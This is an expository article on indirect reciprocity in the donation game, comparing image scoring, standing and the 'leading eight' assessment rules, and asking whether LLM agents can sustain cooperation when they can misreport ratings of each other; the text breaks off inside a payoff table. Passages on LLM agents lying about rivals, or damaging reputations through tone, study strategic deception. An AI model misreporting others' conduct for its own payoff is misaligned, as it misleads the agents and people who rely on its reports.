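# Indirect reciprocity and image scoring among LLM agents that can misreport ratings

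## The donation game, reputations and reports

Indirect reciprocity can keep strangers cooperating. People help those who have helped others, so someone who does a good deed is later helped by a third party. Biologists use the idea to explain why humans cooperate so much with non-relatives, and economists use it to explain trust between traders who will never meet again. Computer scientists have recently begun to study it in groups of AI agents. Indirect reciprocity depends on reputations, which are based largely on what people tell each other.

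### One round of the game

The standard model is the donation game. Two players meet, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor may pay a cost c to give the recipient a benefit b, with b larger than c, or may refuse, which costs and gives nothing. Take c = 1 and b = 5. If the donor helps, the donor ends at −1 and the recipient at +5, so the pair is 4 better off in total. If the donor refuses, both stay at 0. The recipient has no move to make. (The literature calls helping "cooperation" and refusing "defection", and a defector is a player who always refuses.)

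Helping costs the donor 1 point and refusing costs nothing, so a donor who will never see the recipient again, and whose decision nobody else will hear about, does better by refusing. Suppose everyone plays twice, once in each role. If all donors help, each player gains 5 as recipient and loses 1 as donor, for a net of 4. If all refuse, each nets 0. A lone refuser among helpers nets 5, so although every player prefers a population where all help to one where all refuse, each would do better still as the only refuser.

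### Returns from a third party

When the same two players meet repeatedly, a donor who refuses to help can expect to be refused later, so helping can be in the donor's own interest. This is called direct reciprocity. The biologist Richard Alexander contrasted it with indirect reciprocity in *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), where he argued that moral systems are fundamentally systems of indirect reciprocity.

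Sigmund (2013), in *The basis of morality*, describes two forms of indirect reciprocity that Alexander proposed. In one, help travels in a circle, with A helping B, B helping C, and C helping A. Boyd and Richerson analysed such circles in 1989 and found them fragile, since a single break anywhere stops the help from returning. In the other, A helps B, C sees it, and C later helps A. Alexander imagined that A and C would then keep trading favours, so that reputation served mainly to find good partners for direct reciprocity. Later modellers dropped this continued exchange. In their games no two players meet twice, but cooperation can still hold because D has seen C help A and will help C in turn.

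The economist Robert Sugden proposed the idea of standing in a 1986 book, arguing that refusing to help a recipient with a bad reputation should not harm the refuser's own reputation. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, built the model from which most later work starts. Each player in the model has a score that rises with every act of help and falls with every refusal.

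### From an act to a reputation

It takes four steps for A's good deed to lead a stranger to help A. An observer sees the deed, judges it, and reports the judgement to others. A later donor, paired with A, then acts on the reports that have reached them.

Most models use two rules. The assessment rule assigns the donor a good or bad reputation based on an observed act. The action rule determines whether a donor helps, given the recipient's reputation. A discriminator, the central type of player in this literature, helps recipients with a good reputation and refuses the others.

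Assessment rules differ in how much the observer has to know. Suppose A refuses to help B, who has a bad reputation. Under a first-order rule, the observer considers only the act and marks A down. Under a second-order rule, the observer also considers B's reputation and can treat the refusal as justified. A third-order rule adds A's own previous reputation, so the same refusal might leave a good player good and a bad player bad. The number of possible rules grows quickly with the order, because each rule must assign "good" or "bad" to every case it distinguishes.

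| Order | What the observer takes into account | Cases | Possible rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | the act | 2 | 2² = 4 |
| Second | the act and the recipient's reputation | 4 | 2⁴ = 16 |
| Third | the act and both players' reputations | 8 | 2⁸ = 256 |

An action rule that depends on both reputations covers four cases, so there are 16 possible action rules and 256 × 16 = 4,096 complete strategies. According to *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005), Ohtsuki and Iwasa examined all of them and found eight, the "leading eight", that keep cooperation stable when reputations are public and errors are rare. Under all eight, a justified refusal to help does not harm a player's reputation. But to know whether A was right to refuse B, an observer must know B's reputation, which may depend on whom B refused earlier, and so on.

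Whether observers agree also matters. Under public assessment, everyone holds the same opinion of a given player at any moment. Under private assessment, each player keeps their own opinion of every other player, and these opinions can differ because players saw different things or judged them differently. Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 work includes both versions. In the first, each player has a single score that everyone can see. In the second, each player keeps a separate score for every other player, and only the recipient and a few random onlookers update their scores for the donor after each act.

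Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) point out in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* that under public assessment, the population as a whole updates reputations, so a deviant individual can change how it acts but not how anyone is rated. Judging and reporting are a single automatic step in these models, so players have no way to lie.

### Evolving populations and reasoning players

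Theorists ask of any such system whether it would last, and they have two tests for that.

One concept of stability comes from biology. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once common, it earns strictly more than any rare alternative. Players don't need to understand the game, because strategies that earn more will spread through inheritance or imitation. The test is whether a small group of deviants would spread or die out.

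The other comes from economics and assumes that players think ahead. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player could gain by departing from its own at any point in the game, including points that play would never reach. This last condition rules out empty threats. A player who threatens to refuse to help defectors must still want to refuse when it meets one.

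Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, worked out this second test for a donation game in which players alternate between the two roles and meet a new partner each time. A player values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, where γ is at most 1. Say that donors help only those who have never defected. Helping then costs c now and secures b one round later, worth γb today, and the same trade recurs for as long as the game lasts. So helping pays if γb is at least c, or γ ≥ c/b. With c = 1 and b = 5 a player needs to value the next round at only a fifth of the present one, which is not a demanding condition. (For the threat to be credible, turning away a defector must not itself count as a defection. Otherwise the donor who carries out the punishment would be throwing away a good name.)

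Cooperation also requires that the players not know which round is the last. If they know, they refuse in that round, so they have no reason to help in the round before, and cooperation unravels back to the start. If only the donor and the recipient know of each act, Zhu and colleagues prove that universal refusal is the only equilibrium, even in an endless game. If the recipient can broadcast a message about what the donor did, cooperation becomes possible again at the same threshold, γ ≥ c/b, for instance when recipients report truthfully. Universal refusal remains an equilibrium too, and cooperation collapses into it if all recipients send untruthful messages.

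The two tests can disagree. In a population of discriminators who never make mistakes, everyone has a good reputation, so a newcomer who helps unconditionally earns exactly what the discriminators earn. A reasoning player has no reason to switch strategies when the payoffs are equal, but in an evolving population unconditional helpers can multiply by chance. Once discriminators have become scarce, defectors thrive by exploiting the unconditional helpers.

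Both tests seem relevant to AI agents. An agent that knows the payoffs can reason about them, and developers who keep the agents that earned the most are running a selection process, even if they don't think of it that way.

### How a reputation goes wrong

A player can end up with an undeserved reputation, or none, because nobody saw the act, or because someone misjudged or misreported it. The models treat these three causes very differently.

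Without an observation, the later donor has to guess the recipient's reputation. Nowak and Sigmund showed in 1998 that cooperation among discriminators can be stable only if q, the chance of knowing the recipient's reputation, exceeds c/b. In the running example, donors must know the reputation of more than one recipient in five. Missing observations are as likely to hide generous acts as refusals.

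Honest mistakes enter the models as an assessment error: with probability μ an observer assigns the opposite of what the rule prescribes. If the rule would give a good reputation with probability R, Glynatsi and colleagues write the actual probability as

(1 − μ)R + μ(1 − R).

Take μ = 0.05 and a recipient of good reputation. A donor who helps gets a good rating 95% of the time, and one who refuses gets it 5% of the time. The difference, here 0.90 or 1 − 2μ, is the rating gap, and it measures how much a donor's behaviour still matters to the donor's name. More observers can repair this sort of damage if their mistakes are independent and they pool their verdicts. With three judges and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong verdict drops from 5% to about 0.7%. (Under private assessment they don't pool, and a mistake then leaves two observers in disagreement, which can breed further errors.)

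A false report is a rating or message that differs from what the reporter observed, and it is a lie when it serves the reporter's aims. A garbled message that serves no aim acts much like an honest mistake, but a lie targets a particular player. Suppose a share λ of raters always call a certain rival bad, while the others rate honestly with μ = 0.05. The rival's rating gap shrinks to 0.90 × (1 − λ). At λ = 0.5 the gap is 0.45, and a rival who always helps gets good ratings from only 47.5% of raters, so a majority vote among many raters will probably condemn a helpful player. Adding raters corrected the honest mistakes, but here it makes the wrong verdict more likely because the liars all err in the same direction about the same player.

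This damage can also change how the rival behaves. If the rival expects to meet one later donor who helps only well-rated agents and relies on a single rating, a good deed is worth 5 times the rating gap. At λ = 0.8 that is 0.90, less than the cost of 1, so the rival does better by not helping. Unlike μ, which is a fixed property of the surroundings, λ can change. If lying raises an agent's payoff, others will copy it or reason their way to it, and λ will rise.

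It is less clear how much of this happens in practice. Giardini, Balliet and colleagues (2021) observe in *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* that almost all models and experiments assume gossip is honest, although people lie to improve their own reputations, to damage competitors and sometimes out of kindness. The few simulations that drop this assumption have conflicting results, which the reviewers attribute to differences in how they model dishonesty. Reputation systems, they explain, tolerate a fixed error rate but are vulnerable to strategic lying. Evidence from people is more mixed. In an experiment by Peters and Fonseca that the review describes, lies were twice as frequent when the gossipers competed with each other, but they had no discernible effect on levels of trust.

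### Agents that rate each other

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. An LLM agent is an LLM that has a goal and a memory and can choose actions and send messages. In Zhu and colleagues' system, each agent starts with instructions that describe the game and tell it to pursue its own long-term payoff. It keeps a record of its own encounters and has access to a public log of gossip. One module chooses whether to help, and another writes messages about what other agents did. After each round, the agent reviews its record and adds its conclusions to memory.

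In this design, the recipient's message need not match what the donor did. The recipient writes it after receiving or missing the benefit, and a false message is penalized no more than a true one. But a rating can influence how other agents act. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) make this explicit by giving each agent separate policies for acting and rating. The rating policy affects an agent's payoff only through the reputations that later donors act on. They trained a single learner, which exchanged numbers between 0 and 1 instead of text, only on its own payoff. It learned both whom to help and how to rate, reaching 99% of the payoff that full cooperation would yield. The other agents followed fixed rules and the experiment did not test deception, but it is good evidence that self-interest alone can shape how an agent rates.

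Other agents usually can't check a report. To call a rating of 2 out of 5 wrong, a third agent would have to know what the donor did, what reputation the recipient had at the time and which assessment rule the rater applies. Free text carries more information, but it also gives the writer more room to mislead. The gossip in Zhu and colleagues' system comes in five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, so a witness can damage a donor's reputation through tone alone, without misstating any facts. Only the two participants saw the act, and the donor has an obvious interest in disputing a bad report. Everyone else can only compare the report with their own encounters. A platform that logs payments can confirm that money moved, but not that one agent gave another careful advice.

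In 1998, Nowak and Sigmund wrote that indirect reciprocity was likely to involve deception and manipulation, but they left both out so that they could solve their model. In 2005 they described a system of public labels that would keep even fully rational players cooperating, and added that agreeing on it seems to require an institution that can guarantee honest labelling. LLM agents that work for different owners have no such institution by default. Can indirect reciprocity still keep them cooperating when nobody can verify their ratings of each other and each agent may gain by misreporting? The answer depends partly on the assessment rule, because an observer who excuses justified refusals must rely more on other agents' reports than one who judges only the act. The rest depends on how often the agents lie, whom they lie about, and whether any scheme can make honest ratings benefit the rater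 more than false ones.

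## Image scoring: judging agents only by what they did

Image scoring is a first-order rule, meaning that observers judge a donor only by whether it helped, so they need very little information. Nowak and Sigmund showed in 1998 that it can establish cooperation in a population that starts with a random mix of strategies. Within five years, other theorists showed that the discriminators who sustain this cooperation would earn more by behaving differently.

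### The 1998 simulations

In the basic version, scores are public and run from −5 to +5. Every player starts at 0, gains a point for helping and loses one for refusing. The recipient's score doesn't change either way. Each player also has a threshold k, between −5 and +6, and helps any recipient whose score is at least k. A player with k = −5 therefore helps everyone, and one with k = +6 helps nobody, because no score gets that high. Nowak and Sigmund call a strategy cooperative if k is 0 or less, because a player using it helps newcomers, who have no record yet.

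The computer picks a donor and a recipient at random 125 times per generation in a population of 100. A player therefore takes part in 2.5 meetings on average and almost never meets the same partner twice. Helping costs the donor 0.1 and gives the recipient 1, so the benefit is 10 times the cost, compared with 5 times in the running example (b = 5, c = 1). At the end of the generation, players leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. The offspring inherit their parent's threshold but start with a score of 0.

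In the run Nowak and Sigmund describe, the thresholds k = −4, −1 and 0 dominated after 20 generations. After 150 generations nearly everyone had k = 0, and after 166 no other strategy was left. Players with k = 0 are the strictest cooperators, who help newcomers but refuse anyone whose score has dropped below zero.

Cooperation needed only about two meetings per lifetime, even though a player then has just a one-in-four chance of being a donor first and a recipient second. That is the only order in which a defector can be punished for refusing to help.

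Cooperation no longer lasted once Nowak and Sigmund added mutation, giving each offspring a 0.1% chance of a random new threshold. The population then cycled between strategies. Discriminators with k = 0 or −1 gave way by chance to players with k = −4 or −5, who help almost everyone. Defectors exploited these players and took over, until strict discriminators displaced them. When Nowak and Sigmund left out unconditional helpers, cooperative periods lasted much longer. Frequent invasions by defectors also protect cooperation, because each failed invasion reduces the number of unconditional helpers before they become common.

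Limited information made cooperation harder. In the version where players keep separate scores for one another, about ten random onlookers saw each meeting, or roughly half of the smallest population (20 players) and a tenth of the largest (100). A donor who knew nothing about a recipient assumed a score of 0. Over ten million generations, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population with 20 players, 47% with 50 and 18% with 100.

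### How much donors must know

Nowak and Sigmund derived their condition on q, the chance that a donor knows the recipient's score, from a simpler version of their model with two scores and two strategies. A player's score is good if they helped the last time they were a donor, and bad if they refused. Players are either defectors or discriminators, and in this version discriminators also help recipients whose score they don't know.

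Consider a donor in a population made up almost entirely of discriminators. Refusing saves c. When the refuser next needs help, the new donor knows of the refusal with probability q and withholds b, so the expected loss is qb. Helping pays only if

qb > c, or q > c/b.

The game must also last long enough for that loss to occur. Nowak and Sigmund calculate that the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With b = 5 and c = 1, that is 1.5 rounds when donors know every score (q = 1), 5 rounds when q = 0.3 and 9 rounds when q = 0.25. At q = 0.2, no number of rounds is enough. With full information and an average of ten rounds, discriminators do better than defectors only if they make up more than about 24% of the population, so a lone discriminator cannot spread among defectors.

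The condition resembles Hamilton's rule from kin selection theory, under which helping a relative can evolve if relatedness exceeds c/b. In indirect reciprocity, the chance of knowing someone's reputation takes the place of relatedness.

### The rating gap

Now let every donor know every rating, but let observers make mistakes with probability μ. Suppose a player acts as donor once and then, as recipient, meets a discriminator who goes by the rating from that act. The player's expected payoffs are

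- after helping: −c + b(1 − μ)
- after refusing: bμ

The difference is b(1 − 2μ) − c, where 1 − 2μ is the rating gap, so helping earns more than refusing only if b times the gap exceeds c. With μ = 0.05 the gap is 0.90, and helping earns 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 points more than refusing. The gap also shrinks if the later donor knows the rating only with probability q. It becomes q(1 − 2μ), and with μ = 0 the condition is again q > c/b.

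The recipient's reputation doesn't affect this calculation, because under image scoring a donor who helps gets a good rating with probability 1 − μ and a donor who refuses gets one with probability μ, whether the recipient is good or bad. Helping a bad recipient is therefore worth the same 3.5 points as helping a good one. A discriminator who refuses to help a bad recipient saves 1 point but loses 4.5 in expected help.

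If observers make many more mistakes, the donor does best to refuse every recipient, even those with excellent reputations. At μ = 0.45 the gap is 0.10, so a donor who helps gives up 1 and gets back only 0.5. The best reply is therefore either to help everyone or to help no one, depending on the gap. Helping only recipients with good reputations is a best reply only when b times the gap equals c exactly, and then every other policy does just as well.

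Nowak and Sigmund remarked that discriminators lower their own scores when they refuse to help low scorers. This is a problem because only discriminators reward helping, and each of them would get a higher payoff by helping everyone.

### One mistake leads to another

Errors also spoil the reputations themselves. In a population of discriminators, a donor who meets a good recipient helps, and so deserves a good rating. A donor who meets a bad recipient refuses, and so deserves a bad one. Either way the donor ends up with a copy of the recipient's reputation, apart from a chance μ that the observer gets it wrong. Let g be the share of players with a good reputation. Once that share has settled,

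g = (1 − μ)g + μ(1 − g),

which simplifies to 2μg = μ. So g is 1/2, however small μ is, as long as it isn't zero.

The error rate μ only affects how fast the share of good reputations falls toward one half. If everyone starts out good and each player acts once per round, the share after t rounds is ½ + ½(1 − 2μ)^t. With μ = 0.05, it is 67% after 10 rounds and 56% after 20. With μ = 0.01, it takes about 100 rounds to fall to 57%. In the long run, discriminators help only half the time, and their average payoff from one turn as donor and one as recipient drops from 4 to 2.

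*Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay, 2024) proves that reputations under image scoring always settle at a single equilibrium, and its general formula gives one half in this case. The result is the same under public and private assessment, because observers never use the recipient's reputation. A few players of another type can move the equilibrium far from one half. With μ = 0.05, the formula gives 74% good reputations in a population of 90% discriminators and 10% unconditional helpers, and 26% if the other 10% are defectors. Unconditional helpers interrupt the copying of reputations from recipient to donor, because they get good ratings even for helping bad recipients.

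Mistakes in acting can be even more damaging, because donors who mean to help sometimes fail, but people seldom help by accident. The equations in *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator* (Brandt and Sigmund, 2005) imply that if everyone is a discriminator and knows every reputation, no good reputations survive. A donor who fails to help gets a bad reputation, those who then refuse to help that donor get one too, and nothing offsets these losses. Knowing less helps if donors give the benefit of the doubt to players whose reputations they don't know. If they know only 80% of reputations and 5% of intended donations fail, about 79% of players keep a good reputation.

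Lee, Murase and Baek (2022), in *A second-order stability analysis for the continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, studied a model of indirect reciprocity in which reputations and donations can take any value between 0 and 1. They slightly disturbed a fully cooperative population and then let it run without further errors. Reputations did not recover under image scoring, but they slowly recovered under a simple form of standing.

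### Why theorists turned against the rule

Without errors, unconditional helpers can spread among discriminators only by chance. Errors give unconditional helpers an advantage, because there are always some bad recipients and discriminators lose out by refusing to help them.

The table gives the average payoff from one turn as donor and one as recipient, with b = 5, c = 1 and μ = 0.05. Each population consists of discriminators and unconditional helpers, and the defector is a rare newcomer.

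| Share of discriminators | Good reputations | Unconditional helper earns | Discriminator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 3.75 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 91% | 3.88 | 3.76 | 2.63 |
| 22% | 94% | 3.94 | 3.94 | 3.94 |
| 10% | 95% | 3.98 | 4.01 | 4.53 |

Discriminators never earn the most. While they are common, unconditional helpers earn more and begin to replace them. Once the discriminators' share falls below 22%, defectors earn more than either.

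Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, used a model of this kind to argue that indirect reciprocity cannot be based on image scoring. As Brandt and Sigmund describe the model, all players play each round at the same time, another round follows with a constant probability, and players who intend to help sometimes fail to. With those errors, image scoring could not sustain cooperation, but a strategy based on standing was evolutionarily stable.

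In 2001, Leimar and Hammerstein compared image scoring with standing in a population with a more complex structure than the usual single pool, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. They also found standing much more effective at fostering cooperation, according to *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (Xia, Gracia-Lázaro and Moreno, 2020). Image scoring also does poorly when agents keep their own opinions of one another. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) tested all 16 second-order rules, which include the first-order ones as special cases, and found that only three, not including image scoring, can be evolutionarily stable.

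### What can be said for image scoring

Brandt and Sigmund accept that discriminating is never strictly the best strategy. In their model, the difference between a discriminator's payoff and a defector's equals the difference between an unconditional helper's payoff and a defector's, multiplied by the share of recipients whom the discriminator helps. The discriminator therefore earns less than the unconditional helper when helping raises an agent's payoff, and less than the defector when helping lowers it.

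Cooperation can still survive in a mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers, at the point where both types and defectors would earn the same. In the example, that mixture contains 22% discriminators, and donors help in almost 99% of meetings. Brandt and Sigmund call this equilibrium stable but not asymptotically stable, meaning that a small disturbance need not grow but the population may not return to its earlier mix. A long enough series of random shocks can therefore move the population to a point where defectors win.

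Small changes to the model remove this weakness. In *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*, also from 2005, Brandt and Sigmund let players learn more about others as they get older. This made the mixture asymptotically stable, so the population returns to it after a small disturbance. The mixture is also stable in models where all players go through the same fixed number of rounds. A plausible reason is that refusing in the last round saves c and has no later consequences, and discriminators refuse more often late in the game, after errors have built up. The instability of image scoring seems to depend quite heavily on details like these, although in all these models unconditional helpers can still enter a population made up only of discriminators.

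#### Longer records

In most of the arguments so far, a single act decides a player's reputation. With a longer record, a player well above the threshold can refuse a defector and still stay above it. Xia and colleagues analysed discriminators who average over several past acts and help anyone whose average is high enough. If the threshold is low, these discriminators keep helping each other while refusing defectors, and in a simplified calculation without errors they out-earn unconditional helpers by c times the share of defectors. Once no defectors remain, this advantage is gone and unconditional helpers can again spread by chance.

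A long scale also lets a population recover from a bad start. Nowak and Sigmund calculated that if all players use k = 0 and scores have no upper or lower limit, everyone ends up helping as long as no more than about 74% of players begin with a score below 0. This calculation leaves out errors too.

A longer record lets players get away with refusing good recipients as well as bad ones, because image scoring treats all refusals alike. Something like this happened in another of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, where donors could stop helping once their own score was high enough. The most common strategy was to help recipients with a score of at least 0, but only while one's own score was below 1. Donors helped in just 55% of meetings. When only some players saw each act, the most common strategy was to keep helping until one's own score reached 4, presumably because many good deeds went unnoticed.

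#### Different payoffs

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, kept first-order records, which cover only a player's own acts, but changed the game. In the donation game, refusing saves c whoever the partner is. They had both partners choose at the same time, and showed that first-order records can robustly support cooperation if refusing is less tempting when the partner helps than when the partner refuses.

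Suppose helping lowers the donor's payoff by 1 if the partner also helps but by 5 if the partner refuses, as it might in a joint project where one person's effort is largely wasted without the other's. If a good rating is worth 4.5, the donor does strictly better by helping partners who are likely to help and refusing those who are not. This incentive is absent in one-way favours, where the recipient has no move to make.

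#### Forgiving some refusals

*A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) keeps the payoffs but makes the assessment rule random. Under its "generous scoring", an observer always gives a good rating for an act that looked like help, and gives one with probability s for an act that looked like a refusal. If observers misread an act with probability μ, the rating gap becomes (1 − 2μ)(1 − s). In a large population, generous scoring is in equilibrium when s makes this gap equal to c/b.

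With b = 5, c = 1 and μ = 0.05, observers would have to forgive about 78% of apparent refusals. This leaves a gap of 0.20, so an agent that helps gives up 1 point and gets 1 point back in later help. Nobody can gain by switching to another strategy, however complicated. The share of good reputations also no longer collapses to one half. It stays at about 98.6% because so many refusals earn a good rating.

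But this equilibrium leaves donors exactly indifferent between helping and refusing, so they have no positive reason to help. If some raters called a player bad whatever the player did, and the others did not adjust s to compensate, the gap would fall below c/b and that player would do better by refusing everyone. The equilibrium therefore seems poorly suited to agents that may lie about each other, because it requires a gap of exactly c/b.

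Universal refusal is also an equilibrium in this model, so Schmid and colleagues simulated which strategies would spread by imitation. When players met for only a few rounds, indirect reciprocity led to more cooperation than direct reciprocity. With many rounds, direct reciprocity led to more, even without observation errors, because populations of defectors were harder to invade when players relied on reputations.

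### What people do in experiments

*Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* cites several experiments in which people rewarded those who had been generous to others. In an early one, Wedekind and Milinski (2000) had students play an anonymous giving game for real money, in which donors could see the recipient's past choices. Donors gave more often to recipients who had given more often. This shows that people discriminate between recipients, but not which assessment rule they use, because someone who gives often tends to have a good reputation under both image scoring and standing.

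Milinski and colleagues (2001) tested standing against image scoring by placing in each group a player who never gave. Under standing, refusing to give to this player should not harm a player's reputation, while under image scoring it should count like any other refusal. The results fitted image scoring better. Brandt and Sigmund call the experimental evidence for standing disappointing, and Xia and colleagues attribute the weak support to imperfect information and gossip during the experiments. People may well think some refusals are justified but find it too hard to track who refused whom.

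Laboratory behavior is also an uncertain guide to which strategies would last. Brandt and Sigmund point out that many participants help because someone has just helped them, without looking at the recipient's record. In their model, defectors always drive out players who follow that rule, and they know of no theoretical explanation for its popularity.

In *Three essays on indirect reciprocity*, Marietta Leina (2024) gave participants scores that followed a given rule and compared how much they helped, rather than trying to infer which rule people use. One experiment compared image scoring with Leimar and Hammerstein's version of standing. Helping cost every participant the same in some games and cost some participants more in others.

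Image scoring led to more helping overall, especially when costs were equal. Standing did more to direct help towards those who helped, and participants with low costs formed what Marietta Leina calls cooperative "clubs". The extra helping under image scoring fits the rating gap argument, because a donor who wants a good score has as much reason to help a bad recipient as a good one.

In a second experiment, she compared a two-valued form of image scoring, Sugden's stricter version of standing, and a control condition without reputations. She also paid participants for accurate predictions of how often others would help. Sugden's rule sustained reciprocal helping best, and participants' beliefs about each other strongly affected how well the rules worked. Together with the 2001 results, this suggests that people can use standing well when someone else keeps track of it for them.

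## Standing: judging a refusal by who was refused

Under image scoring, a discriminator who refuses to help a defector gets a bad reputation for it. Sugden's standing rule removes this penalty. Every player is publicly in good or bad standing. A player in good standing loses it by refusing to help someone else in good standing, but not by refusing someone in bad standing.

Suppose A refuses to help B, and C then meets A. If B was in good standing, A is now in bad standing and C can safely refuse A. If B was in bad standing, A's refusal was justified and C should help A. Under image scoring, C would refuse A in both cases.

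Versions of the rule differ in how a player gets out of bad standing. *Rating rules in the helping game* (Marietta Leina, Patel and colleagues, 2025), which Sugden co-wrote, compares two of them. In Sugden's original, players in bad standing recover only by helping someone in good standing. In Leimar and Hammerstein's version, helping anyone is enough. Many later models use a simplified version, called simple standing, in which observers ignore the donor's own earlier reputation. A donor gets a bad reputation for refusing a good recipient and a good reputation for anything else. Bad players can then recover just by refusing other bad players, which seems too generous, but the simplification makes the mathematics much easier.

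### Four ways to treat bad recipients

Simple standing is one of four rules that give the same ratings for actions toward good recipients but different ratings for actions toward bad ones. The table follows *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2017).

| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
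|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

For discriminators to keep cooperating, refusing a bad recipient must leave the donor better off than helping one. It must also leave the donor with a good reputation, or bad reputations will spread from recipients to donors. Image scoring meets neither requirement. Shunning meets only the first. A donor who meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whether it helps or refuses, so it is better off refusing and saving c. But each refusal creates another bad player, and in a population of discriminators the share of good reputations falls to one half, as it does under image scoring. Simple standing and stern judging meet both requirements.

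Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues simulated all four rules with 400 players arranged in a ring, who played only with their neighbours and shared a single opinion of each player. Observers and donors each made mistakes 1% of the time. Under shunning, discriminators could take over the population, but donors helped in at most 60% of meetings. Image scoring reached about 80% at best, with discriminators in the minority. Simple standing and stern judging both reached almost full cooperation once the benefit was large enough.

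Stern judging, unlike simple standing, penalizes donors who help bad recipients. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that this rule evolved in a model where selection acted on groups as well as individuals. They attribute this to the rule's lack of ambiguity, since in every situation one of the two choices, helping or refusing, earns a good reputation and the other a bad one.

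Marietta Leina and colleagues object to penalizing players who help someone in bad standing. They start from a few principles for a fair rule, including that helping should never earn a worse rating than refusing. Only four of the 256 possible third-order rules satisfy all of their principles: Sugden's version of standing, Leimar and Hammerstein's version, two-valued image scoring, and a stricter variant of image scoring. They accept that the penalty can stabilize cooperation, but they think a player in bad standing has merely opted out of a practice of mutual help, so it is wrong to speak of punishment.

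In this defence of standing, good standing is like membership of a club whose members owe help only to each other. Marietta Leina and colleagues also describe a view in which a good rating rewards kindness. On that view, refusing to help can seem unworthy of a good rating even when the recipient has a bad one, so fairness alone doesn't settle the choice between standing and image scoring.

### What the leading eight have in common

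The exhaustive search that produced the leading eight appeared in Ohtsuki and Iwasa's *How should we define goodness?* (2004). In all eight, helping good players is good, refusing them is bad, and refusing bad players can be good because it works as a sanction. Glynatsi and colleagues set out the shared pattern as four principles:

- Maintain cooperation. A good donor helps a good recipient and stays good.
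- Identify defectors. A donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- Justify punishment. A good donor refuses a bad recipient and stays good.
- Forgive. A bad donor who helps a good recipient becomes good again.

These principles also explain why there are eight rules. A third-order assessment rule covers eight cases, and the principles settle five of them. The other three are a good donor helping a bad recipient, a bad donor helping a bad recipient, and a bad donor refusing a bad recipient. Each can count as good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 assessment rules. The assessment rule then determines the action rule, under which a bad donor helps a bad recipient only if helping restores a good reputation and refusing doesn't.

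Simple standing and stern judging are the only two of the "leading eight" rules that ignore the donor's previous reputation. Sugden's original rule and Leimar and Hammerstein's version also belong to the eight. Image scoring and shunning don't, because both give a donor a bad reputation for refusing to help a recipient who has a bad reputation.

When errors are very rare, all eight rules are stable whenever b exceeds c. Glynatsi and colleagues list sixteen more rules that also sustain full cooperation, but these require b to exceed 2c. Under these sixteen, a bad donor refuses a good recipient and becomes good by refusing. This makes a bad reputation less of a punishment, because the donor recovers without giving up c.

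### What a good reputation is worth

Mistakes in real populations are not vanishingly rare. Glynatsi and colleagues derived exact conditions for any error rate, using the long-term value of a good reputation, Δv. This is the difference between what a player with a good reputation and one with a bad reputation can expect to earn over all future rounds if both follow the same strategy.

Take two discriminators under simple standing, one good and one bad. In each round a player is equally likely to be donor or recipient. If both are recipients next, the good player receives b, the bad player receives nothing, and both keep their reputations. If both are donors next, they make the same choice and observers judge them by the same rule, so the difference between them disappears. Therefore

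Δv = ½(b + Δv) + ½ × 0,

which gives Δv = b. On average a player is a recipient once between two turns as donor, so a good reputation is worth exactly one act of help.

The value of a good reputation to discriminators is the same under any second-order rule, but third-order rules can change it. Take b = 3, c = 1 and an assessment error of μ = 0.05. Under simple standing, a good reputation is worth 3. Under Sugden's original rule, the general formula gives about 3.15, because a bad player who meets another bad player has no way to recover in that round. Under Leimar and Hammerstein's version, it gives 2.90, mainly because bad players who want to recover will help each other, so a bad reputation does them less harm.

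The stability condition multiplies this value by the rating gap, which is how much helping raises the chance of a good rating, and compares the result with the cost of helping. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if and only if

- rating gap × Δv > c wherever the strategy tells the donor to help, and
- rating gap × Δv < c wherever it tells the donor to refuse.

This must hold for every combination of the donor's and recipient's reputations. Under image scoring, the gap is the same for all recipients, so discriminators can't satisfy both conditions. Under standing, the gap depends on the recipient.

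With a good recipient, the gap under simple standing is 1 − 2μ = 0.90, the same as under image scoring. Helping therefore gains 0.90 × 3 = 2.7 in future help for a cost of 1. With a bad recipient, the donor gets a good rating 95% of the time either way. The gap is 0, and refusing is strictly better because it saves 1. So the whole condition for simple standing is

(1 − 2μ)b > c.

At an error rate of μ = 0.05, cooperation is stable if the benefit exceeds about 1.11 times the cost. At b/c = 3, it is stable for any error rate below one third.

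Good reputations also last, because a discriminator who follows the rule deserves a good rating whether the recipient is good or bad, and gets it with probability 1 − μ. So 95% of players are rated good at any time, and donors help in 95% of meetings. A player whom an observer has wrongly rated bad has a 95% chance of regaining a good rating on their next turn as donor, and anyone who refuses them in the meantime still deserves a good rating.

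The next table gives the payoff from one turn as donor and one as recipient, again with b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 0.05. Nearly everyone is a discriminator, and the other two types are rare newcomers.

| Assessment rule | Good reputations | Discriminator earns | Unconditional helper earns | Defector earns |
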